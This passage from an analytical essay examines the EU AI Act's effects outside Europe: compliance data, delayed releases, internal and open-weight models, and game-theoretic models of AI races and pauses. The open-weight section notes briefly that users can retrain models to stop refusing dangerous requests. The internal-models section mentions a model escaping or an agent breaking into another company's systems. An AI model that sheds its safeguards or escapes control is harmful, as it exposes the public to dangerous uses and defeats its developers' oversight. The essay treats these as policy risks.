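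Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. Having headquarters outside the EU doesn't establish this, because the Act also covers foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU, as the article later explains. An American medical software company that sells to German hospitals may cite the Act because it has to obey it. The figures don't distinguish such companies from those that have adopted European rules by choice.

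Mentioning the Act does not show that a company complies with it. Only 12.4% of all the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it. Foreign companies that cited the Act did better than EU companies on basics such as board oversight, but this may be because careful companies are more likely to mention it.

The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article about the same data, concedes that the real test is whether people affected by AI can challenge harmful results. It adds that American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning their services only for Europe, as one would expect when it is cheap to offer separate versions of a product.

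Mentions of the Act are much rarer on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched 4.2 million of the cards on which people describe the models, datasets and applications they share. Two of the researchers read the matches and removed false ones, which left 1,394 cards that mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000. They also found mentions in 41 of about a million discussions and in 132 of about 73 million records of changes.

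Most of the cards that mentioned the Act said that the project complied or that someone else was responsible for complying, but few explained how. One developer argued that the Act's model rules did not apply because training had used fewer than 10^23 operations, mistaking the Commission's non-binding test for a limit in the law.

A low count is weak evidence that the Act has no effect. Few of these millions of projects belong to the companies with the strictest duties, and many don't have to mention the Act. A developer may also have changed a model without naming the law that prompted the change. The count does suggest that any effect on large developers has not spread widely among people who share AI online.

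European rules can affect users everywhere when companies change their products in response. The owners of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, announced that they had retired versions 2.0 and 2.1, partly to simplify their range and partly to prepare for the EU's AI Act. The change affected people who relied on those versions in Brazil as much as those in Germany, though it doesn't show whether either group became safer. The owners may have wanted to drop the old models anyway.

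Companies can easily make different legal promises in different regions, as their privacy policies show. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 developers in five countries. They compared successive versions sentence by sentence and found 3,463 edits, many in sections about data collection or users in particular places. The main causes were new products and action by regulators.

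So regulation changes what these companies publish, but the changes need not apply to everyone. OpenAI, for instance, has a separate privacy policy for Europe. The documents also run only to August 2025, when the Act's rules for models were just beginning to apply, so they are better evidence of the effects of privacy law than of the Act. A company can also adapt a policy for one region by adding a paragraph, but making a separate version of a model may require training it twice.

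Summaries of training data should reach users outside the EU more easily, because anyone can read a published summary. A Brazilian novelist could use one to look for signs that a developer had trained on her books, though in practice she might struggle. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that the lab had found summaries for about two-thirds of the models it thought should have one. The lab graded 38 of them, mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No developer had listed the specific websites it collected data from, although the official template calls for them.

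The number of missing summaries depends on how the lab interprets the law. It found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and acknowledges that OpenAI may not need a second one if Sol is built on Luna. Among Chinese developers, it found a summary only from MiniMax. The lab counted in the first week of enforcement, so later counts may find more. Still, the requirement does little for people elsewhere if companies comply poorly in Europe.

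### What companies would have done anyway

Even if developers follow European rules everywhere, the Act may not be the reason. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before the Act entered into force in August 2024. Meta published a framework in February 2025 and then refused to sign the European code, so it was willing to make some safety promises without accepting the EU's version of them.

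The companies may have been anticipating the law, since the Commission proposed it in 2021 and the European Parliament was debating rules for their models by 2023. But they also had reasons unrelated to Europe, including pressure from their own staff and from the American and British governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and several already had.

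AI companies also influenced the EU's rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, model developers took part in drafting the code, and the Commission describes its safety chapter as a set of state-of-the-art practices. Where the code contains practices that leading developers already followed, the EU has adopted them from Californian companies, so finding those practices in Brazil is not evidence of a Brussels Effect.

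Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests on every model and would have run eight without the Act. Only the two tests added because of the Act count as a benefit that Brazilians get from European regulation. An estimate of the EU's own gains should also leave out the other eight, because the baseline risk already reflects them.

But the Act could matter a great deal without adding any tests. A developer that falls behind its rivals will be tempted to drop the slow and expensive ones. If a legal duty requires those tests, dropping them risks a heavy fine rather than just the bad publicity of breaking a voluntary promise. If the threat of a fine keeps all ten tests in place, the Act has made the model safer even though nothing visible has changed. To detect this effect, researchers would have to compare developers that depend on European sales with similar ones that don't, to see which cut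 their testing when competition got tougher.

Researchers could more easily find out whether a developer gives Europeans a safer version of a model by sending it the same dangerous requests from accounts in Paris and São Paulo. If the model refused equally often in both places, the protection would extend beyond Europe, whatever the reason. If it refused less often in São Paulo, Brazilians would be getting less protection than the developer had shown it could provide.

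The Act should make the most difference to developers that would otherwise do little testing. But the EU's leverage over a developer depends on how much it sells in Europe, and the large American developers that earn the most there mostly had safety frameworks already. Chinese developers, which sell little in Europe, would lose very little by ignoring the Act.

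## How developers and users can escape one jurisdiction's rules

A rule can lower risk where it applies and raise it somewhere else. Climate economists measure this leakage as

leakage rate = rise in emissions abroad ÷ cut in emissions at home

If a carbon price leads European steelmakers to emit 100 million tonnes less, and foreign steelmakers expand and emit 14 million tonnes more, the leakage rate is 14%. Branger and Quirion's 2014 review of 25 studies found the same average rate, with typical estimates of 5% to 25%. With a levy on carbon-intensive imports, the average fell to 6%. These figures came from simulations. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) used trade data to look for leakage after the EU's carbon market started and found no evidence of it in manufacturing.

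For AI, the equivalent would be the extra risk a rule causes outside its reach, divided by the risk it removes inside. If the AI Act cut the expected harm from models sold in Europe by 10 units, but people switching to other models added 3 units, leakage would be 30%. Nobody has measured this, and AI risk has no unit as convenient as a tonne of carbon dioxide.

Delayed products and departing companies are easier to count than leakage, but counting them does not measure it. A European who gets a new assistant six months late has lost something, but the delay makes the world more dangerous only if she uses a riskier one in the meantime. If a Chinese laboratory releases a model that it would have released without the Act, that is not leakage either, even though the Act does not cover the model.

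### Training abroad

Training a model in another country does little to help a developer escape the EU's AI Act, because the Act's duties depend on where the company sells the model. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Even the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place, so that developers don't gain an advantage by training under weaker copyright standards, according to the Act's preamble.

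Several leading European start-ups keep their headquarters in Europe but train in the United States, according to Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, cited in UDN's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*. He said they do so because Europe lacks computing capacity and because its rules, including those on copyright, are uncertain. The article names no companies, so it is hard to tell how much each reason matters. *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) puts the American share of frontier computing capacity at about three-quarters but gives no source. If that figure is even roughly right, many start-ups would train in the United States even if the EU had no AI Act.

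When a company moves its training out of Europe, Europe loses investment and jobs, and its officials lose the chance to visit the people doing the training. But European users and global safety lose little as long as the company still sells the model in Europe and has to meet the AI Act's duties there.

### Products withheld, delayed or reduced

A developer that keeps a model off the EU market altogether avoids the Act's duties for models. Applications are harder to keep outside the Act, because it also covers AI systems abroad whose output people use in the EU. An American agency that used a model withheld from the EU to screen applicants for a job in Paris could come under the high-risk rules once they apply. Slaughter and May, another law firm, warns that providers may be unable to control where output goes, leaving them with open-ended legal risk.

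The best data on withheld models come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI and the source of the 11% figure mentioned earlier. GovAI examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7%. Together these make 68 cases, apparently counting a model twice if its developer delayed or withheld it in both places. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power.

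Most delays did not keep Europeans from using the best model available. The exception was Claude 3 Opus in 2024, which reached Anthropic's web app in the EU 71 days late while it was the top-ranked model. European developers could still use it from the first day through Anthropic's API. Meta held back the largest share of its releases, with about 26% late or absent in the EU.

The table lists some prominent cases, including two in which American policy or a company's own caution caused the delay.

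| Product | What happened | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI assistant, June 2024 | Meta paused its European launch | The Irish data protection regulator had asked Meta to delay training on users' posts | A text-only version arrived in March 2025 |
| Llama 3.2 models that process images, September 2024 | Meta's licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Unpredictable European regulation | The licence for Llama 4 in April 2025 kept the exclusion |
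| Apple Intelligence, June 2024 | Apple withheld it from European iPhones | The Digital Markets Act | It arrived in spring 2025 |
| Siri AI, June 2026 | Apple said it would not launch it on European iPhones and iPads | The Digital Markets Act | Apple gave no launch date, but planned to offer it in the EU on Macs, watches and headsets |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic withdrew it worldwide | An American order to restrict access by foreigners | It returned within weeks |
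| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic gave it only to selected partners | Its ability to carry out cyberattacks | The EU's cybersecurity agency got access in September 2026 |

Companies blame three EU laws for delayed releases, depending on the product (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). The GDPR affects training on personal data. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms to open parts of their products to competitors. The AI Act regulates the models themselves, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any release.

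That finding covers only the first ten months in which the Act's duties applied to these models, before enforcement began. GovAI's researchers have cautioned that enforcement could still create barriers, according to Figueiredo (2026). But none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in Europe in the first five months of 2026, when the duties already applied. Mario Mariniello, also of Bruegel, expects companies to adapt their models to the Act because none wants to give up the European market, according to UDN.

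Apple's dispute with the Commission is about rival assistants' access to user data and has little to do with AI safety. Apple says it proposed a version of Siri AI for Europe that would limit what rival assistants could see, and that the Commission accepted none of its suggestions. According to Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage*, Apple claims the DMA would force it to give any assistant direct access to users' private data. This is only Apple's account, and Apple opposes much of the law. Still, the DMA's duties cover the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not the Mac's, which would explain why Apple could offer Siri AI on the Mac but not on the iPhone or iPad.

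Siri AI in Europe and the text-only Meta AI are products with features removed. Removing features can help a developer with the GDPR or the DMA, but it helps much less in avoiding the AI Act's duties for frontier models. If a developer sells Europeans a text-only service built on the same model that makes images elsewhere, it still has to test that model. To avoid the strictest duties, it would have to sell Europeans a less capable model that fell outside the systemic-risk category.

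European users lose the most when developers withhold or reduce products in Europe. A European hospital that waits a year for better software goes without its benefits for that year, while people in Brazil lose nothing. The world also becomes less safe if enough Europeans turn to riskier alternatives, or if developers keep the models that most need testing out of Europe. In the second case, the developer loses European sales but avoids the tests, and someone could still use the model to attack a European hospital.

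### Models kept inside the company

A developer can also build a powerful model and use it only internally. In September 2026 Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argued that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a model goes on the market. Incidents in a controlled test environment might therefore escape the rules. He saw a similar gap in the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to reduce systemic risks but does little about a model that is not part of their service.

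The text of the AI Act mostly supports him, because Article 2(8) exempts research and testing. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape in which an agent breaks into another company's systems fits that definition poorly.

However, the exemption is narrower than his argument suggests. It applies only before a model goes on the market, so a company would find it harder to invoke for tests of a model it already sells in Europe. Internal use is also different from testing. Recital 97 of the Act says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, unless these are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025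 accordingly treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for processes that are essential to such a product or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

If a Californian developer used an unreleased model to screen every request that European customers send to its chatbot, the guidelines would probably cover that model. They probably would not cover a model used only to suggest experiments for the next training run, though one could argue that research is essential to the company's products. Only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation, so neither the preamble nor the guidelines can settle the matter.

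Trade press reports have sometimes described the Commission's powers too broadly. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, wrote that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows evaluations, but a developer could object that Article 2(8) exempts an unreleased model.

Even where the Act applies, the Commission may not know that an internal model exists. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups warned EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to develop ways of checking those claims, including how much computing power a company used. California has addressed part of the problem more directly. Its SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal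 use, as Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, notes.

The gap mainly threatens global safety, because an internal model can escape, be stolen or help its developer build something more dangerous even if it has no European customers. Europeans also lose when a company shares such a model with a few partners but not with them. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited three months for Mythos 5. CEPS (2026) estimated that defenders have about six months before openly available models match a new frontier capability, so by that estimate ENISA lost about half of its preparation time.

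### Open-weight models from elsewhere

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The Act still applies if a company makes the weights available in Europe as part of its business, but is hard to enforce. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. It may also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices or sales in Europe.

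In the summer of 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and then published the full weights, as Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* recounts. This came weeks after Anthropic had withdrawn its newest models. A European company that had built its software on downloaded weights could have kept working through such a withdrawal. But open models also let users get around safeguards, because someone who runs a model privately can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

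The Commission's guidelines say that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of this, so a person who makes a model dangerous this way would usually have none of a model provider's duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* warns that a business can still be fined if it misjudges its position.

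A developer that excludes Europe in its licence, as Meta did, may shift its duties to companies that use the model there. According to the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. A small firm in Lyon could then have to give the Commission documentation about a training run it knows almost nothing about.

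Open-weight models can also be powerful without reaching the threshold for systemic risk. A Commission spokesperson told Out-Law, a legal news service, in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how to reach frontier capabilities with less computing power. Martens, by contrast, expects hundreds of models to pass the threshold within a few years, and says it is not yet clear how the AI Office and the Commission will supervise them. Both could be right, because computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only if it is aware of the model.

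Most of the danger from foreign open-weight models exists because the Act's reach is limited. Leakage is the additional danger the Act causes, such as the harm done when a European company chooses an untested open model because the Act has made a tested one more expensive or unavailable. The company's customers bear some of that risk, and so do people elsewhere if its choice helps fund a careless developer.

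### When a weak rule lowers safety

A rule can also cause leakage without anyone leaving the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. Their paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, shows that a weak rule that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe.

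In the simplest version of the model, the developer first chooses how much safety to build in, and the application company then adds more. The two companies share the revenue, which equals the product's final safety level because customers pay more for safer products. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 units of safety. Beyond that point, a further improvement would cost a company more than its half of the extra revenue. The product reaches 0.50, and each company earns

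0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator now requires the application company to bring the product's safety up to 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the two companies already achieve. If the developer stops investing, the application company has to add all 0.49 itself. Its profit falls to about 0.005, which is still enough to keep it in business. The developer gets half the revenue at no cost and earns 0.245, more than before. It therefore stops investing, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

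That is a small drop, but a weaker rule can do more damage. If the two companies split the revenue equally, the developer gains by investing nothing under any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50, so a requirement just above 0.375 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. A requirement above 0.50 makes the product safer, though the application company does nearly all the safety work. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak rule backfires whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The range of rules that backfire widens as the developer's share grows.

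Regulating both companies can make both better off. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.50 and the final product must reach 1.00, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not rely on a private promise to meet these levels, because the application company would gain by cutting its own effort once the developer had invested.

This result is possible, but no one has measured it in a real market. Laufer, writing for Fast Company Middle East, says the model is not an assessment of any existing law. It also treats safety from either company as interchangeable, although he acknowledges that an application company cannot easily find weaknesses in the AI model it builds on. If the developer did less, the product could meet its formal requirement and still contain dangers that nobody had looked for.

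The same formulas show what could happen when the EU regulates local companies that use a foreign developer's model, although the paper does not cover national borders. Suppose the developer earns 15% of its revenue in the EU and the rest in countries without rules. It builds one model for everyone, and all its business customers are otherwise alike.

| Rule in the EU | Safety built into the model | Safety of products in the EU | Safety of products elsewhere |
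|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Products must reach 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Products must reach 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Products must reach 0.60 and the model 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

With a rule only for European products, the developer's work on safety no longer raises its European revenue, because its customers there have to reach the required level whatever the developer does. The work still raises revenue in the other 85% of its market, so the developer cuts its effort by 15%. With the stricter requirement of 0.60, Europeans get safer products and Brazilians get less safe ones. Weighted by sales, the loss of safety outside Europe is about twice the gain in Europe, a leakage rate of more than 200%.

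The rule in the last row avoids this by requiring the developer to keep doing what it did before. European companies still pay for the additional safety in Europe, but Brazilians lose nothing. A market jurisdiction may find it easier to regulate only local hospitals and software firms, since they cannot ignore its inspectors. In this example, doing so moves costs from a foreign developer to local businesses and makes the shared model worse.

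The AI Act places duties on developers as well as on companies that build or use high-risk systems. The danger would be in enforcing local companies' duties strictly while letting foreign developers neglect theirs. If the developer of an open-weight model earns nothing in Europe, the EU may be able to regulate only the local companies. Strict enforcement against them would not lead the developer to cut back on safety, since it has no European revenue at stake, but the hospital in Lyon and its software supplier would have to find and fix the model's faults themselves.

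## When a country that hosts leading developers restrains them alone

The United States or China could lose a lead in AI if it restrained its own developers, and that would matter much more than the expense of compliance. If Washington ordered American laboratories to stop training more capable models for a year, Chinese laboratories would keep working, and the commercial and military advantages of having the best models would shrink or pass to China. The pause would make the world safer if Chinese laboratories also slowed down or were too far behind to build dangerous models before it ended, but more dangerous if a less careful laboratory built them first.

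Neither country has tried this, so most of the argument rests on mathematical models of races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that differ in their skill at building AI and choose how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's care is also the probability that its AI works safely, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster with two teams is 50% when no team knows any team's skill, including its own, and 67% when every team knows every team's skill. With five teams, the chances are 80% and 83%. In the model, the risk is lower when teams are less hostile to each other.

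*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extended this to two states and added luck, so that the more capable state doesn't always win. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely, because cutting corners then does more to help a state win. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart but take more risks if they are close. On balance, openness about capabilities lowers the risk unless small leads are very decisive. False beliefs can also start a race. In the late 1950s, Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

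The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues can be used to work out what happens when a government forces the leading team to be more careful, though they did not ask this question themselves. If everyone knows that the leader is 0.3 ahead, and hostility is at its maximum, the leader chooses a care level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Suppose its government now requires 0.5. The rival can then win by choosing a level just under 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to about 80%. If the government instead requires the maximum of 1, the rival can win with a level of almost 0.7, and the chance falls to about 30%. Any requirement between 0.3 and 0.6 makes a disaster more likely. A requirement above 0.6 makes it less likely, but the leader's country has then let a rival it hates win.

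### How long a lead lasts after the leader stops

A government considering a pause would want to know how soon its rival could catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from what the leader has already worked out, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap between them:

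follower's speed = own research + diffusion rate × gap

Suppose the leader is 100 points ahead and the follower is advancing by 16.7 points a month, 3.4 from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. At that speed the follower would cover the gap in six months, so the leader has a six-month lead.

If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy. When the gap has halved to 50 points, diffusion adds only 6.6 points a month and the follower's speed has dropped to 10. After six months it is still 31 points behind. Closing those takes another six months, so a six-month lead buys a 12-month pause. In general,

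months to catch up = ln(1 + u) ÷ diffusion rate

where u is diffusion divided by own research at the moment the leader stops. Here u is 3.9 and the diffusion rate is 0.133, which gives 12 months.

The 12 months is an input to Gan's model, though, not a result. Both it and the six-month lead come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed forecasts of AI development. Gan calculated that for the two figures to be consistent, diffusion would have to account for about 80% of the follower's progress. That share would be 94% if the lead were four months and 58% if it were eight.

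Nobody has measured how much of a follower's progress comes from its own research, and how long a leader can pause before being caught depends heavily on that share. If a follower six months behind kept pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up in six months. If it also had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. American officials who assumed they had a year could therefore find they had less than half that.

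A leader can also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's full model, that is about 13% of the leader's top speed at the same level of capability. The leader could do this with less than 1% of its computing power, compared with 50% in a full race. But it would end only just ahead, with no time to respond if the follower did better than expected.

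### Domestic rules that raise global risk

The full model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work behind machine learning to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at top speed. Dangerous AI systems create risk while they exist, and training more capable ones adds to it. Safety research reduces both kinds of risk, but the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world if the follower races throughout.

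| What the leader does | Global risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Part caused by the follower | Global risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and keeps doing safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| Uses 5% of its computing power for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| Slows down whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |
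| Lets its researchers use only older models | 87% | 36% | 97% |

With a foreign rival, the last two rules raise global risk in the scenario shown in the middle columns, where the first country to finish ends the danger. They slow the leader mostly near the end, when models are most capable, so the follower can catch up and the world has two very dangerous programmes instead of one. Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. The two rules look sensible to a regulator who considers only domestic laboratories, because without a rival the ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 65% and the rule on older models lowers it to 68%.

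This result is uncomfortable for safety policy because rules that get stricter as models become more capable are common, including in the large developers' own frameworks. But the result assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI to intervene. If both countries carry on to the end, the ceiling is no worse than racing and the rule on older models is slightly better. The benefit of a unilateral pause also nearly disappears, because the follower eventually builds the same dangerous systems.

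The percentages are illustrative. The starting risk of 75% is a judgement from the same AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan says that the figures are not estimates of real countries' capabilities or of catastrophe risk. The best unilateral pause also lowers the risk at a slower pace of development, from 87% to 49% in a version where the period lasts 36 months. A more basic limitation is that the follower never reacts to the leader, either by relaxing when the leader pauses or by speeding up when it sees a chance to win. Gan does let both sides choose in a separate part of the paper, about how long an agreement to pause could last.

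### When pausing pays even if the rival races

Reactions are central to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, who ask when a selfish state would stop pursuing superintelligence. Their model has two states, each of which races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins causes none. Four things then determine what each state should do:

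- the capability gap between them
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the loser gets nothing
- the cost of losing control of the technology, measured against the value of winning safely
- technological uncertainty, which makes it harder to tell who will win

They base the 15% on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. That is a reasonable basis for taking the danger seriously, but the surveys didn't compare racing with pausing, so the 15% is better read as an assumption.

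The model has four outcomes, depending on the four inputs. In "Preemption", both states race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. In "Trust", each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. In "Safe Harmony", both pause.

The formula in their appendix gives the cost of catastrophe above which a state should pause even if its rival races. Take two equally capable states, a winner who gets everything, and fairly low uncertainty (0.1 in their units). If both race, each has a 42.5% chance of winning safely, and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one of them pauses, its chance of winning falls to 18.2%, but any victory is safe, so the chance of catastrophe falls to 12.3%. The pausing state gives up 24.3 percentage points of safe victory to remove 2.7 points of catastrophe. This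 is worthwhile if

cost of catastrophe ÷ value of winning > 24.3 ÷ 2.7, or about 8.9

using unrounded figures. If the rival is also pausing, a ratio of 1.6 is enough. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the two states are in the Trust outcome, where each will do whatever it expects the other to do.

A clear leader has a much lower threshold for pausing alone. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. Pausing alone lowers its chance of winning safely by 12.6 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 9.3 points, so it should pause once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard keeps racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6, so the leader pauses alone when the ratio is between 1.4 and 3.6.

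Whether real governments are above these thresholds depends on what they think losing control would involve. Someone who pictures human extinction could easily rank it nine times as bad as victory is good, but someone who pictures an expensive accident would not. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, pointing to polls, experts' open letters and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't show whether the American or Chinese government would put the ratio at 1 or at 9.

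The bigger problem with using this result to defend a moratorium is that pausing in the model means slow and careful development, not a halt. A state that pauses against a racing rival of equal strength still has an 18% chance of building superintelligence first. If pausing meant that a state could not win, the rival would win every time and the chance of catastrophe would stay at 15%. The pausing state would give up its chance of victory without making anyone safer, which would not be worthwhile however bad a catastrophe would be.

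The model also uses a single number for both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, the threshold for equal states would fall from 8.9 to about 5.2. A pause would therefore be easier to justify when racing is safer, because in the model a racer that takes less risk also gains less speed. In reality, a technology could be both fast and fairly safe, or slow and dangerous.

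The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists agree that it can be safe. Readers can check the algebra themselves, but the affiliation is a reason to look closely at the assumptions, such as that a pause removes all risk from the state that pauses.

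### Why the models give different advice

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, the first country to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) takes almost all the gains. A catastrophe would hit both countries equally whoever caused it, so a country that waits still suffers if its rival causes one. Because the harm from catastrophe is the same whether a country deploys or waits, doubling that harm doesn't persuade either country to wait. Tan recommends changing the payoffs instead, by making whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the harm or by sharing the winner's gains with the loser.

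The two papers differ on whether one country's restraint changes the chance of catastrophe. It does in Roussel and colleagues' model, because the careful country may still win, but not in Tan's, because the rival will deploy in any case. Someone who believes that an American pause would only change which country causes the disaster should favor Tan's model, however bad they expect the disaster to be.

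| Model | How bad a catastrophe can be | What the loser of a safe race gets | Number of competitors | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | At most as bad as a rival's success when hostility is highest | Less as hostility rises | Any number | Reduce hostility and the number of teams |
| Gan, on acting alone | Counts only its probability | Gives it no value | Two | Slow down early or evenly, and protect the lead |
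| Roussel and colleagues | Many times as bad as losing | Anything from nothing to the full value of winning | Two | Pause if the catastrophe would be bad enough |
| Tan | Any size, and equal for both | Almost nothing | Two | Use liability or share the prize |

Armstrong and colleagues' teams take such large risks because they consider losing as bad as a disaster, so a gamble that ends in disaster leaves them no worse off than losing. If the disaster can be ten times worse than losing, as Roussel and colleagues allow, the same teams become much more cautious.

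Restraint by one competitor is generally less useful when there are more competitors. If two other countries kept racing, a careful leader would be less likely to win, and its care would protect fewer people. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which each additional company leads the others to put more of their resources into speed. But in the same model, if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors slow down too, because they have less to fear from being late.

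Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, similarly argue that when a state races, its opponents become more likely to race. If they are right, a country that announces a sprint to stay ahead of China may push China into a race it would otherwise have avoided. But a rival might also treat restraint as an opportunity. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up. If the leader pauses for too long, the laggard could catch up and become less careful.

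Even rules that bind every developer help only in some races. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled short races in which careless developers work faster but may suffer a setback. If carelessness makes them 1.5 times as fast, regulation is useful only when the chance of a setback is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range everyone is better off taking the risk, and above it developers choose to be careful without regulation.

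### How companies treated restraint in 2026

AI companies face a similar choice. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. In its model, a company that stops can lead its rival to stop too, provided the rival quickly sees that it has stopped and each believes the other is rational. If trust is low enough, both continue until a disaster occurs.

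A month later, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version of its safety framework, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' formula predicts, since the leader in their model takes more care the larger its lead. The change also gives rivals a reason not to rely on such promises.

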